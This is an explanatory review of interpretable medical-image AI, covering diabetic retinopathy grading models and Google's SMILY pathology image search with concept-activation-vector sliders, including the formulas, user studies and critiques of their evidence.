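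In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the simpler task of detecting whether a photograph shows DR. General multimodal language models, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, had an average AUC of 0.685, and medical ones had 0.868. A general image network with a single trained layer on top did about as well as the medical models, at 0.867. General language models that struggle to detect the disease seem unlikely to label its smallest lesions reliably.

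Neither benchmark reports accuracy for individual lesion types such as haemorrhages or IRMA. Neither includes the largest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so how well those models would label lesions is still unknown. A useful test would withhold the grade, include healthy eyes, and report missed lesions and false alarms separately for each lesion type.

### Learning lesion patterns from grades alone

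The grader in *Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) learns from photographs and their grades, without lesion labels, segmentation models or language models. It must base each grade on 14 visual patterns that it treats as signs of disease.

The network covers the photograph with a fine grid and a coarse grid and describes each cell with 128 numbers. It compares these numbers with a set of prototypes, which are learned lists of the same length. Fourteen prototypes are intended for lesions and 16 for normal retina. Each cell's match scores add up to 1, so a cell that closely matches the normal prototypes must score low on the lesion prototypes.

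The grades provide the training signal. A grade 0 photograph should have almost no cells that match a lesion prototype, while a photograph of grade 2 or above should have some. Neither requirement applies to grade 1 eyes, because their microaneurysms may be too small for the grid. A further penalty stops the lesion prototypes from spreading over the whole retina.

For each lesion prototype *k*, the model averages the strongest matches in the photograph to get a presence score *x*ₖ between 0 and 1. It then adds up the 14 scores:

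*z* = α(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₄*x*₁₄)

*P*(grade > *r*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*z* − θᵣ))], for *r* = 0, 1, 2, 3

The weights *w*ₖ are positive, α sets the overall scale, and the four thresholds θᵣ rise with the grade. Suppose the thresholds are −1, 1, 3 and 5, and an eye has a severity score *z* of 2. The probabilities of exceeding grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then 95%, 73%, 27% and 5%. The probability of exactly grade 2 is 73% − 27% = 46%, which makes it the most likely grade. If one prototype contributed 1.5 of the 2 points, removing it would lower the score to 0.5 and make grade 1 the most likely.

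This arithmetic is easier to follow than VLM-GCR's exchange of messages, because a user can see what each pattern contributed. However, the model cannot apply DR's 4-2-1 rule as written, because the formula doesn't use the quadrant of each haemorrhage and the presence score for a fine prototype averages only the 16 strongest cells. Once 16 cells match fully, further haemorrhages add nothing to that score.

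Zhang and colleagues trained on five public datasets and tested on a sixth, rotating until each had been the test set. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its distance from the correct grade. The model averaged 0.761, compared with 0.725 for the best competing method and 0.710 for an ordinary classifier. Its average accuracy was 61.8%, barely above the 61.6% of the most accurate competing method, so its advantage came mainly from making smaller errors. On DDR, it was less accurate than the ordinary classifier (65.4% against 67.9%) but had a higher kappa. The simple sum seems to help with unfamiliar photographs, since replacing it with a small neural network that received the same 14 scores lowered the average kappa to 0.715.

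The 14 prototypes have no names. To test whether they respond to lesions, Zhang and colleagues compared the matching cells with expert outlines of four lesions. The matches were good on DDR and IDRiD, but on FGADR they were close to chance for microaneurysms and haemorrhages, and heatmaps from other networks did better for several lesions. FGADR's looser outlines explain part of this. When the researchers allowed a tolerance around each lesion, the AUC for microaneurysms rose from 0.532 to 0.723, though the prototypes still did worse than the heatmaps on haemorrhages. An ophthalmologist would have to inspect and name each prototype before the model could give a concept explanation, and a prototype that responds to several lesions might not fit any name.

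A prototype can also learn something that isn't a lesion. Researchers added an artificial marker to training photographs so that it correlated with disease severity. When the marker lay inside the retina, adding it to DDR photographs changed 48% of the prototype model's grades, compared with 25% for an ordinary classifier. Reversing the marker's relation to severity also lowered the prototype model's kappa more than the ordinary classifier's. The model computes grades only from its 14 "lesion" scores, so the marker must have changed those scores, which means they don't necessarily measure lesions.

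### Adding a route around the lesions

PARAGraph, from Zhang and colleagues, gives the grader named lesions and a second source of information. Segmentation models trained on IDRiD and FGADR first outline the lesions. Each lesion becomes a graph node that records its type, appearance, size and position. Other nodes group lesions by type and by region, and one node describes the whole image.

The graph produces a score for each grade, and a separate branch produces another directly from the whole image. PARAGraph adds the two:

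*s*ₖ = *s*ₖ(graph) + *s*ₖ(image)

Suppose the graph scores an eye 3.0 for moderate and 1.5 for severe, while the image branch scores it 0.5 and 2.5. The totals are 3.5 and 4.0, so the predicted grade is severe, even though the graph's scores alone would give moderate. A list of lesions would then be a misleading explanation for the grade. The whole-image node can have a similar effect inside the graph.

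The extra branch is useful because segmentation models miss lesions and PARAGraph doesn't model new vessels, which the researchers leave to future work. On DDR, the full model reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.886, and removing both whole-image routes reduced it to 0.868. But a version with no lesion nodes, only the optic disc and the whole image, reached 0.879, so nearly all of the accuracy was available without explicit lesions.

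The finished model still uses lesions. When the researchers deleted every detected lesion at test time, kappa fell from 0.887 to 0.595. A model trained with a lesion graph can come to depend on it, even if another model could have learned to grade almost as well from the image. But errors in lesion type left kappa near 0.88. This suggests that the model relies more on where lesions are and what they look like than on the segmentation model's labels, such as haemorrhage or exudate, which are what a doctor would read.

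The researchers also estimated how much each lesion contributed to the grade. In 56 DDR photographs with expert outlines, removing the most important fifth of the lesions lowered the probability of the predicted grade by 0.08 on average. Among the lesions, microaneurysms contributed most at grade 1 and haemorrhages at grades 2 and 3, as the grading scale would suggest. Whole-image features mattered particularly at grades 0 and 4. The lesion list is therefore likely to be least complete for proliferative eyes (grade 4), where the doctor most needs to check the reason for the grade.

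In *HierarchiRetina*, Uddin and colleagues gave a grader both the photograph and outlines of four lesions and the blood vessels, but its grades depended entirely on the photograph. On 3,714 validation photographs, kappa was 0.7726 with the correct outlines, 0.7725 with all outlines removed and 0.7724 with outlines from a different patient. The model had learned to keep the connection to the outlines almost closed. When the researchers retrained it with the connection open from the start, the outlines still made no difference.

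A clinician who sees plausible lesions next to a plausible grade in such a system could easily assume that the lesions led to the grade. Uddin and colleagues conclude that the outlines help a doctor review the photograph but do not explain the grade. They suggest that the photograph may already supply the information in the outlines. *A Dual-Edge Spatial-Jacobian Image Graph for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Ullah, Razzak and Jameel, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Maps of lesion evidence alone gave a kappa of 0.672, an image embedding gave 0.827, and combining both with vessel measurements gave 0.831. Uddin and colleagues recommend removing the lesion input, or swapping it for another patient's, before anyone claims that the lesions explain a model's grades. Either test takes little work once the model is trained.

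## How concept sliders change a search for similar images

Similar-image search retrieves pictures from past patients, along with their diagnoses, for the doctor to compare with the new case. It doesn't diagnose the new case. Unlike in a grader, concepts here let the doctor specify what kind of resemblance matters.

SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) is a prototype that Google researchers built for pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining thin slices of tissue. In prostate cancer, a pathologist assigns a Gleason grade, which indicates how severe the cancer is likely to be. How much the glands have fused helps distinguish grade 3 from grade 4, and the grade usually determines the treatment. Pathologists who are unsure often look for similar images in textbooks or ask a colleague, and SMILY was meant to make that search faster.

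### Searching an archive by appearance

Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019) describe the search itself in *Similar image search for histopathology*. A digital slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, while a tumour on it may be only 100 pixels across, about a millionth of the slide's area. Written notes usually describe the whole slide, so a text search can find the slide but not the tumour.

SMILY therefore divides the slides into patches of 300 by 300 pixels, and a neural network turns each patch into an embedding of 128 numbers. When a pathologist selects a region, the network calculates its embedding, *q*. The program then measures the straight-line distance from *q* to each stored embedding, *x*:

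*d*(*q*, *x*) = √[(*q*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *x*₂)² + … + (*q*₁₂₈ − *x*₁₂₈)²]

The patches at the smallest distances, called the nearest neighbours, are the search results.

The network learned to measure similarity from groups of three everyday photographs, two from the same class, such as dogs, and one from a different class. Training adjusted the network until the matching pair lay closer together than the mismatched pair. Hegde, Hipp and colleagues report using about 500 million photographs from 18,000 classes, although Google's announcement, *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (Hegde and Cai, 2019), puts the number of photographs at 5 billion. The training set included no pathology images. By contrast, Google's *Enhancing medical image discovery* describes a later search of the Imaging Data Commons archive that uses digital pathology embeddings.

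Tissue on a slide has no correct orientation, so SMILY stores eight embeddings for each patch, covering four rotations and their mirror images. It shows each patch only once, in the orientation that best matches the query. It also removes results within 1,000 pixels of each other so that the page doesn't fill with views of the same tissue. The designers chose to show about 15 results per page after pathologists told them how many they could take in. In a test with roughly a billion patches and 400 computers, the median search took 1.3 seconds.

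To measure accuracy, Hegde, Hipp and colleagues checked whether at least one of the first five results showed the same tissue feature as the query, such as a nerve or an artery. On prostate tissue, SMILY succeeded for 62.0% of queries, compared with 44.2% for an older method that uses hand-designed image features and 28.3% for random results. SMILY's mistakes were often understandable, such as returning a vein for an artery.

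### Why one measure of similarity cannot suit every question

The accuracy of a search depends on what counts as a match. When the researchers searched breast, colon and prostate tissue together, SMILY found the right tissue feature for 65.3% of queries, but the right feature from the right organ for only 40.0%. The organ matters to someone comparing prostate cancers, but someone who wants to know what an artery looks like may not mind which organ it comes from.

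Hegde and colleagues list other things that "similar" could mean, including the same stain, the same stain intensity and the same kind of lesion. Suppose a patch shows both fused glands and inflammation. A pathologist grading the cancer wants other images with fused glands, while a colleague studying the inflammation wants images that show it too. Both select the same patch, so SMILY calculates the same embedding and gives them the same results.

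A better network would not solve this problem, because the patch does not indicate which question the pathologist has in mind. Hegde and colleagues suggest that a search without this information should return a varied set of results. A varied set is more likely to include something useful, but it leaves room for fewer of the images a particular pathologist wants. The alternative is to let the pathologist adjust the search.

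### Cropping a region or choosing examples

In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) added three controls to SMILY. Each control replaces the query *q* with a new query, *q*′, without changing the network or the stored embeddings.

With refine-by-region, the pathologist crops the image to the part that matters, such as one gland, and the crop becomes the new query. SMILY compares it only with archived crops of a similar size. The network accepts only certain shapes. If the pathologist draws a long, thin crop, SMILY finds the nearest acceptable shape and outlines it in red to show which part of the image the search will use.

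Cropping works less well for a pattern that extends across the whole image. For these cases, refine-by-example lets the pathologist choose some of the search results and ask for more like them. SMILY averages their embeddings:

*q*′ = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the embeddings of the *n* chosen images. The original query no longer plays any part, because pathologists in early trials found the results easier to interpret when they depended strongly on the chosen examples.

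Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of 128, and the chosen images were at (0.7, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.9). Their average would be (0.7, 0.5), which keeps the first value, where the images agree, and takes the midpoint of the second, where they differ. Averaging also keeps unwanted features that the images share. If both contain a lot of stroma, the connective tissue around the glands, the new search will tend to return images with a lot of stroma too. The method also requires at least one good example in the results so far.

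### Moving the query towards a concept

Refine-by-concept needs neither a crop nor a good example. The pathologist moves a slider labelled with a concept, such as "fused glands", and SMILY shifts the query:

*q*′ = *q* + *aV*

Here *V* is the concept activation vector (CAV) for fused glands, and *a* is the slider setting. The user makes *a* positive to search for images with more of the concept, or negative to search for images with less.

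Suppose again that each embedding has two numbers. The query is at (0.2, 0.5), and the CAV is (1, 0), so only the first number changes when the slider moves. Image A is at (0.25, 0.5) and image B at (0.7, 0.45). With the slider at 0.5, the new query is

*q*′ = (0.2, 0.5) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.5)

| Query | Distance to image A | Distance to image B | Nearest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift: (0.2, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.50 | A |
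| After the shift: (0.7, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.05 | B |

Image B now ranks first. It has more of the concept than the original query, but its second number is almost the same, so it still resembles the query in other respects.

Expanding the squared distance shows how the slider balances the two:

‖*q* + *aV* − *x*‖² = ‖*q* − *x*‖² − 2*a*(*V* · *x*) + *C*

The term *C* is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the order of the results. The first term measures how far an image is from the original query. The second reduces that distance for images further along the concept direction *V*, and the reduction grows with *a*. In the example, image B ranks above image A once *a* reaches about 0.28. When *a* is very large, the second term outweighs the first, and every query returns much the same images, those furthest along *V*.

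Kim and colleagues had already used CAVs to sort pictures. They ranked photographs of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example photographs of CEOs showed suits and ties. A slider can pick up such associations too, so its name may not fully describe what it does.

TCAV uses only a tiny step along the CAV, while SMILY takes a much larger one and retrieves the images near the new position. Every result shows real tissue, because SMILY doesn't alter the pathologist's image or generate a new one. Cai and colleagues suggest using the slider for questions such as "If this image had more fused glands, how would it affect diagnosis?" The results can suggest an answer, but they come from other patients, whose tissue may differ in ways other than gland fusion.

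### How labelled images became sliders

Cai and colleagues asked pathologists to list the concepts that matter for diagnosing prostate cancer. The final list covered tissue structures, visual patterns and flaws introduced during slide preparation. Two pathologists then labelled which concepts each of 100 images contained. The researchers fitted a CAV for each concept with a linear classifier, as in TCAV, using randomly selected images without the concept as negatives.

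To test how many labels a slider needs, they also fitted CAVs to smaller sets of labelled images and compared them with the CAV fitted to the full set. They used cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). With 20 labels, the similarity was about 0.9, or an angle of 26 degrees. If both CAVs have a length of 1, a slider setting of 0.5 moves the query 0.45 in the direction of the full CAV and 0.22 at right angles to it.

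This means that people can create new sliders with little labelling and without retraining the network. But the comparison only shows that a CAV made from 20 labels has nearly the same direction as one made from the full set. If the full set is biased, for instance because most images with fused glands came from one laboratory with a particular stain, both CAVs will include the stain.

The labels also recorded only whether a concept was visible, whereas the slider lets users ask for more or less of it. An image further along *V* may have more extensive fusion or may just be easier for the classifier to recognise, because the fitting process does not distinguish between the two.

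A direction that separates images with a concept from those without it can be a poor direction for moving a query. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with two-dimensional points in *Navigating Neural Space*. Suppose adding a concept moves an image along (1, 0), but images also vary widely along the diagonal (1, −1) for unrelated reasons. A classifier can separate the two groups best by ignoring that diagonal, which gives it a direction close to (0.7, 0.7). A slider that used this direction would change the second coordinate as much as the first, even though the concept affects only the first.

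Fitting the CAV by subtracting averages avoids this problem. In experiments with artificially added concepts in skin photographs, hand x-rays and synthetic birds, Pahde and colleagues found that subtraction came closer to the true direction, although the classifier separated the images better. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods gave very similar CAVs on their data. SMILY used a classifier. Its developers could test whether this matters by having pathologists compare search results from both versions of the same slider.

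### The negative end of the slider

In early trials, the sliders sometimes gave unexpected results when pathologists asked for less of a concept. The pathologists expected less of "fused glands" to mean glands that had not fused, but SMILY sometimes returned tissue with no glands at all.

This follows from the choice of negative examples. An image without fused glands may contain separate glands or no glands. Suppose the first number in an embedding represents the amount of gland tissue and the second represents how fused it is:

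| Images | Position |
|---|---|
| Fused glands | (1, 1) |
| Separate glands | (1, 0) |
| No glands | (0, 0) |

If three quarters of the negative examples have no glands and the rest have separate glands, their average position is (0.25, 0). For simplicity, let the CAV be the difference between the averages, which is (1, 1) − (0.25, 0) = (0.75, 1). If a pathologist sets the slider to −1 for a query at (1, 1), the query moves to (0.25, 0), where the nearest images have no glands. The CAV represents the presence of glands as well as their fusion, so moving backwards removes both.

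Cai and colleagues therefore fitted relative CAVs, which Kim and colleagues had introduced for comparing related concepts such as brown and black hair. The negative examples for a relative CAV show an opposing concept instead of being chosen at random. If all the negatives show separate glands, the CAV in the example becomes (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Setting the slider to −1 now moves the query to (1, 0), where the images show separate glands.

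In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found in a skin cancer task that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a CAV represents. For a slider, the right negative examples depend on what the user expects "less" to mean. Someone reducing a staining flaw probably wants images without it, while someone reducing gland fusion still wants to see glands. The designers therefore have to ask users what each end of a slider should mean.

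### Testing whether the controls worked

Cai and colleagues tested whether each control changed the search results as intended. Pathologists saw the results with and without refinement side by side and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the desired feature was present in each set. The researchers randomised the sides so the raters could not tell which set was refined.

For refine-by-region, the researchers chose ten images in which the important gland structure filled only about a quarter of the picture. One pathologist cropped the images and two others rated the results. For refine-by-example, they used 40 images, ten for each of four concepts: fused glands, tubular glands, the amount of stroma, and overstaining with eosin, a pink dye. One pathologist selected the query images, another chose the examples, and two more rated the results. The test of the concept sliders used the same 40 images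 and four concepts.

| Control | Query images | Average rating without refinement | Average rating with refinement | Cases with more of the feature after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine-by-region | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Refine-by-example | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Refine-by-concept | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

All three controls clearly increased the desired feature. The slider did better than refine-by-example on the same images, and Cai and colleagues report that it had fewer unintended effects. Refine-by-example reduced the feature in 7% of cases, either because the first results contained no good examples or because the chosen examples had a mixture of features. The figures for refine-by-region can't be compared directly with the others because they come from different images, chosen to suit cropping.

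The 99% figure is good evidence that the CAVs correspond to something pathologists recognise, because a meaningless direction would be unlikely to increase the named concept in almost every search.

However, the ratings measured only how much of the concept the results contained, and a useful slider also has to keep the results similar to the query. A program that ignored the query and always returned the same 15 images of fused glands would score well. By the slider's formula, high settings approach this behaviour. Cai and colleagues do not report the setting they used, and they did not ask the raters how closely the shifted results resembled the query, so the test cannot show how much similarity was lost by adding fused glands. In a separate study, 12 pathologists found the whole tool's results more useful for diagnosis than those of an ordinary search.

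### Naming a concept without being told

A rater who knows that the concept is "fused glands" will look for fused glands and may overlook other changes. Cai and colleagues therefore showed another pathologist sets of results without naming the concept, and asked an open-ended question about which concept or concepts each CAV captured.

The pathologist identified most of the concepts correctly and mentioned nothing else. For fused glands, the pathologist named the right concept but also guessed three others. The pathologist said that two of the three are biologically correlated with fused glands and were less surprising to see than the unrelated one. One pathologist judging four concepts is too small a test to give a reliable error rate, but it exposed side effects that could not be seen in the ratings.

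In the study with 12 pathologists, the fused glands slider also sometimes returned benign stroma at its maximum setting. Benign stroma contains small dots that look like extremely fused glands, so a pathologist asking for signs of a higher cancer grade got some images with no cancer. Cai and colleagues describe such cases as rare. These errors are more likely at the maximum setting, where the search gives the most weight to an image's position along *V* and the least to its similarity to the query.

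*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce unwanted changes caused by correlated concepts. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often occur together, so their CAVs point in similar directions, and using the necktie CAV to edit a face can add a moustache. The cosine similarity between two CAVs determines how far a step along one also moves the query along the other. If both CAVs have a length of 1 and their similarity is 0.6, moving the query 0.5 along one also moves it 0.3 along the other.

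Their method adjusts all the CAVs together and penalizes any pair that is not perpendicular. In their experiments on celebrity faces and synthetic birds, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular and separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, the CAVs can become perpendicular but no longer represent the concepts.

For SMILY, this could help when two concepts occur together in the labelled images but separately elsewhere in the archive. It would help less with the findings biologically correlated with fused glands. A search can return only images that exist, so if nearly all tissue with fused glands also has another finding, nearly all the correct results will have that finding too.

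The stroma problem needs a different solution because stroma only looks like fused glands. Cai and colleagues suggest adding such lookalikes to the negative examples. However, adding benign stroma without glands can also make the other end of the slider return tissue with no glands. The designers might avoid this by fitting a separate CAV for each end. The negatives for "more fused" would include lookalikes, while those for "less fused" would be only separate glands.

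## What pathologists wanted from the search and how they used the sliders

The concept sliders made a chosen finding more prominent in the search results, but this doesn't show that they help anyone reach a diagnosis. Cai and colleagues worked with three pathologists while designing SMILY's controls, then watched 12 pathologists use the finished tool on difficult cases.

### Comparing rival diagnoses

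The design work took several months. The researchers met the pathologists for an hour roughly every other week, at first with paper cut-outs of search results and later with working software.

A pathologist grading a prostate biopsy starts with a hypothesis, such as Gleason grade 3, and a few alternatives to rule out. The three pathologists wanted to see the closest matches from each alternative diagnosis, including those they thought unlikely. One called this a "safety net" and wanted to know "what else could this look like?"

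A plain ranked list makes it hard to compare diagnoses. If the 15 nearest images all show grade 3 cancers, the first page contains no grade 4 cancer, even if the 16th image is grade 4 and looks almost the same. SMILY therefore lets users choose which diagnoses to compare and groups the results by diagnosis. It can also divide one diagnosis into subgroups so that the pathologist sees several variants of it.

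The pathologists also wanted to say which kind of similarity mattered. Sometimes they could point to a single gland. At other times they cared about a pattern across the whole image, which they described with words such as "silky" or "rosette". Their focus could change within a case. A pathologist might want to ignore inflammation while looking at the tissue around it, then come back to the inflammation. Hegde and Cai connect this to how doctors often diagnose, by forming a hypothesis, collecting evidence and returning to earlier hypotheses.

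### The study with 12 pathologists

In the user study, Cai and colleagues compared SMILY with a conventional search that showed the most similar images in a ranked grid and lacked the refinement tools. The 12 pathologists had between 1 and 20 years of experience after residency. Each did a half-hour tutorial and then assessed six prostate images, three with each interface.

Pathologists had previously disagreed about the diagnosis of all six images. Two were borderline between cancer grades, two had an irrelevant feature that was larger than the relevant one, and two contained a variety of patterns. The researchers randomised the order and called the interfaces "Version A" and "Version B".

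The participants rated both interfaces from 1 to 7. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interfaces were equal.

| Measure | SMILY | Ranked list | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.034 |
| Perceived capability | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Perceived benevolence | 5.8 | 2.6 | Below 0.001 |
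| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| Would continue using it in practice | 5.58 | 2.67 | 0.001 |

The questionnaire covered two parts of trust, capability and benevolence (roughly, that the system seems to serve the user's interests). All 12 participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". Frustration, diagnostic accuracy (*p* = 0.55) and confidence in the diagnosis (*p* = 0.7) did not differ between systems.

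Participants clearly preferred SMILY, but some of the ratings are weaker evidence than others. Cai and colleagues tested nine measures and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. A simple correction would require *p* to be below about 0.006, and only the results for benevolence, help with thinking and intended use meet that threshold. Although the two versions had neutral names, participants could see which one had the extra controls and easily guess that the researchers had built it. Because SMILY offered all its tools at once, the ratings don't show how much the concept sliders contributed.

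### What 72 diagnoses could detect

Twelve pathologists each diagnosed six images, giving 72 diagnoses, or 36 for each interface. Cai and colleagues don't report the accuracy figures. If pathologists using the ranked list were right 60% of the time and the diagnoses were independent, accuracy with SMILY would have needed to reach about 88% for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Under the same assumptions, the study would have had only about a one in seven chance of detecting a drop to 50% with SMILY.

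According to the paper's abstract, pathologists preferred the tools "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy". The study had too few diagnoses to support the claim about accuracy. They rule out only a very large loss or gain. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% would take about 360 diagnoses with each interface, ten times as many as the study had. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding subtle differences would require a full clinical trial.

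Having more pathologists assess the same six images would not be enough either, because the result might depend on those images. Using contested images made the task realistic, since pathologists look for similar images when they are unsure, but the paper does not explain how the researchers decided which diagnosis was correct.

### How pathologists used the controls

In the activity logs, pathologists went through an average of 0.4 pages of results to find relevant images with SMILY, compared with 2.6 with the ranked list. The number was lower with SMILY because they usually stayed on the first page and refined the search.

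Pathologists often began by cropping the image to the important region, then made finer adjustments with examples or sliders. One round of refinement took a median of 15 seconds with sliders and 86 seconds with examples, and a series of consecutive rounds took a median of 91 seconds with sliders and 139 seconds with examples. Choosing examples took time, and when the results changed only slightly, users had trouble telling whether the new results were better. The paper doesn't report whether SMILY shortened the total time per case.

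One pathologist noticed that his original image and the examples he was choosing all contained a lot of stroma, so each new search returned more of it. He solved this by switching to a concept slider.

Pathologists picked examples because they looked right, but the sliders made them consider which features produced that look. The list of sliders could also work as a checklist. One participant said that seeing a concept's name reminded them of something they had not tried. Another said the tools had made them think "maybe too much".

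For borderline cases, some pathologists used the fused glands slider to see tissue ranging from separate to fused glands, along with each past patient's diagnosis. They then judged where the new case belonged in that range. The ranked list can't show this range directly because it orders images by overall similarity rather than by the feature that separates grade 3 from grade 4.

Pathologists also used the controls to test their theories about what had caused surprising results. If they suspected that the algorithm was responding to a second gland at the edge of the image, for instance, they could crop out the gland and search again. One participant kept getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, a precancerous change in the lining of the glands, and began to wonder whether the mistake was their own.

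This kind of test can show what caused a result, but it can't always show whether the search tool or the pathologist was wrong. If the precancerous images disappear when the second gland is cropped out, that gland caused them. The gland might only resemble the precancerous change, or it might have the change and the pathologist missed it. The pathologist has to examine the gland again to find out. The danger is that someone crops out the gland, gets the expected results and doesn't look at it again. Some participants started cropping out areas in advance because they had learned that those areas produced poor results.

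### Steering the search towards the expected answer

Some participants used the search results to judge how likely their diagnosis was. They felt reassured if each refinement brought up more images from the category they had in mind. Cai and colleagues recognise that this could lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and overlook evidence against it.

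The sliders carry a particular risk because they can themselves produce results that seem to confirm what a pathologist already suspects. For example, a search might return eight images of grade 3 cancer and seven of grade 4. A pathologist who suspects grade 4 moves the slider toward more fused glands, and the next page has three images of grade 3 and twelve of grade 4. Fused glands are a sign of grade 4, so the slider would have a similar effect on almost any borderline image, and the extra grade 4 images are no evidence about the patient's tissue. Comparing the tissue with images from the slider's whole range is safer, because the pathologist still has to decide which ones it resembles.

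One participant saw the problem and asked how much of the result came from "putting in my subjective interpretation". This person wanted to adjust the visual features without changing the diagnoses in the results. SMILY's diagnosis filter partly allows this. If the page always shows grade 3 and grade 4 images in separate groups, moving the slider changes which images appear in each group, and the number of images in a group no longer looks like evidence for that grade.

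As further safeguards, Cai and colleagues suggest pointing out refinements the user has not tried and alerting the user when a refinement brings up more evidence for a diagnosis outside their current focus. They did not test either. They found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, but their study could easily have missed a 10-point drop in accuracy, so this result is only weak evidence against bias.

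More direct evidence comes from *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI model's estimate. The researchers then looked at cases in which the expert's first estimate was wrong. When the model's estimate was close to it and wrong in the same direction, the model's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's first estimate had 0.25. When the two estimates were more than 15 percentage points apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts therefore seem to have relied more on the model when it repeated their mistake.

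The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers selected the two groups of cases by different rules and because the influences of two nearly equal estimates are hard to separate. Time pressure increased reliance on the model overall but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, weakened the link between agreement and reliance.

SMILY's users choose what evidence to look for, so a study by Mendel and colleagues that Rosbach and colleagues describe is more relevant. In it, 13% of psychiatrists searched for information in a way that favoured their first diagnosis, and those who did were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

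A different risk is that a confounded slider may return wrong results that look plausible. Participants found it jarring when the fused glands slider returned benign stroma, but an error this obvious is unlikely to mislead a specialist. The error would be harder to notice if a slider also brought in some other feature of high-grade cancer. Cai and colleagues' remedy, adding lookalikes to the negative examples, works only for lookalikes that somebody has already spotted.

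Designers could also make a tool present evidence against the user's hypothesis. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a design called evaluative AI, in which the user chooses which diagnoses to examine and the tool gives evidence for and against each. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this design and found that people made more accurate decisions than with a tool that recommended an answer. People also relied on the tool less, but were slightly more likely to ignore it when it could have helped. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the design to skin cancer, with concepts as the evidence. The equivalent in SMILY would be to show the closest images for the rival diagnosis every time the user moves a slider.

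### Whether higher trust is a benefit in itself

Cai and colleagues see the increase in trust as a benefit. Doctors who get a few irrelevant results may abandon a search tool, even if it would have helped with other cases. The controls let them recover from a bad result and learn what the search can do. On this view, automation and the doctor's control support each other, and doctors have to accept a tool before it can improve any diagnosis. The participants also reported less effort, which would be useful even if accuracy stayed the same.

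People may like having controls whether or not the controls do anything. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which social media users were more satisfied with their news feeds when they had a control setting, even if it had no effect. The blinded ratings showed that SMILY's sliders do change the search results, but their effect on diagnosis is unknown, and Cai and colleagues mention that users may believe results are improving when they are not. The largest gain in trust was in benevolence, at 3.2 points, compared with 1.3 for capability. Pathologists can reasonably feel that an adjustable search is designed to help them without having learned how often it is right.

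The sceptical answer seems stronger for a tool that informs cancer treatment. More trust helps patients only if pathologists rely on the search more when its results are sound than when they are misleading. Pathologists answered the questionnaire about trust once for each interface, after all the cases, so their answers cannot show whether this happened. Testing a version of SMILY with sliders that only reshuffled the results would help show how much of the trust comes from having something to adjust.

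### Later tests of adjustable searches

SMILY's concept sliders do not appear to have since entered a clinical trial or routine use. In 2019, Hegde and Cai hoped students would use the tool to search illustrated textbooks and researchers would use it to study how tumours' appearance relates to patients' outcomes, but they announced no deployment.

The closest clinical product is Similar Patient Search, which Siemens Healthineers sells for CT scans of the lungs. A radiologist outlines an abnormal region, and the software returns similar cases with their diagnoses. The user can filter the results with tags such as "chronic" or "infectious". These tags describe the disease and remove results that don't match, whereas a concept slider moves the query towards a visual feature.

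Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, tested the product with three medical students and three radiology residents, who each read 50 scans. The students' accuracy rose from 30.0% to 85.3% and the residents' from 60.7% to 93.3%. These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see. The readers always worked without the search first, and the researchers chose only diseases in its database. The software also included a textbook, so the study partly compared having reference material with having none. The researchers did not measure the effect of the filters separately. One of them worked for Siemens.

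A later test of the same product let readers consult other sources throughout and found a much smaller difference. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, had two residents read 14 scans without the search and again six weeks later with it. Together they got 10 of 28 diagnoses right without the search and 13 with it. One resident accounted for the whole improvement. The paper concludes that the software improves accuracy, although none of its comparisons of the residents' accuracy was statistically significant. When the search was optional, the residents used it for 54% to 64% of scans.

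*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* reports a larger test of image search, with eight radiologists and 108 chest scans. Reading time fell by 31.3% with the search. Accuracy was 42.2% with the search and 34.7% without it. This difference was still not significant (*p* = 0.083), despite about six times as many readings per condition as the SMILY study.

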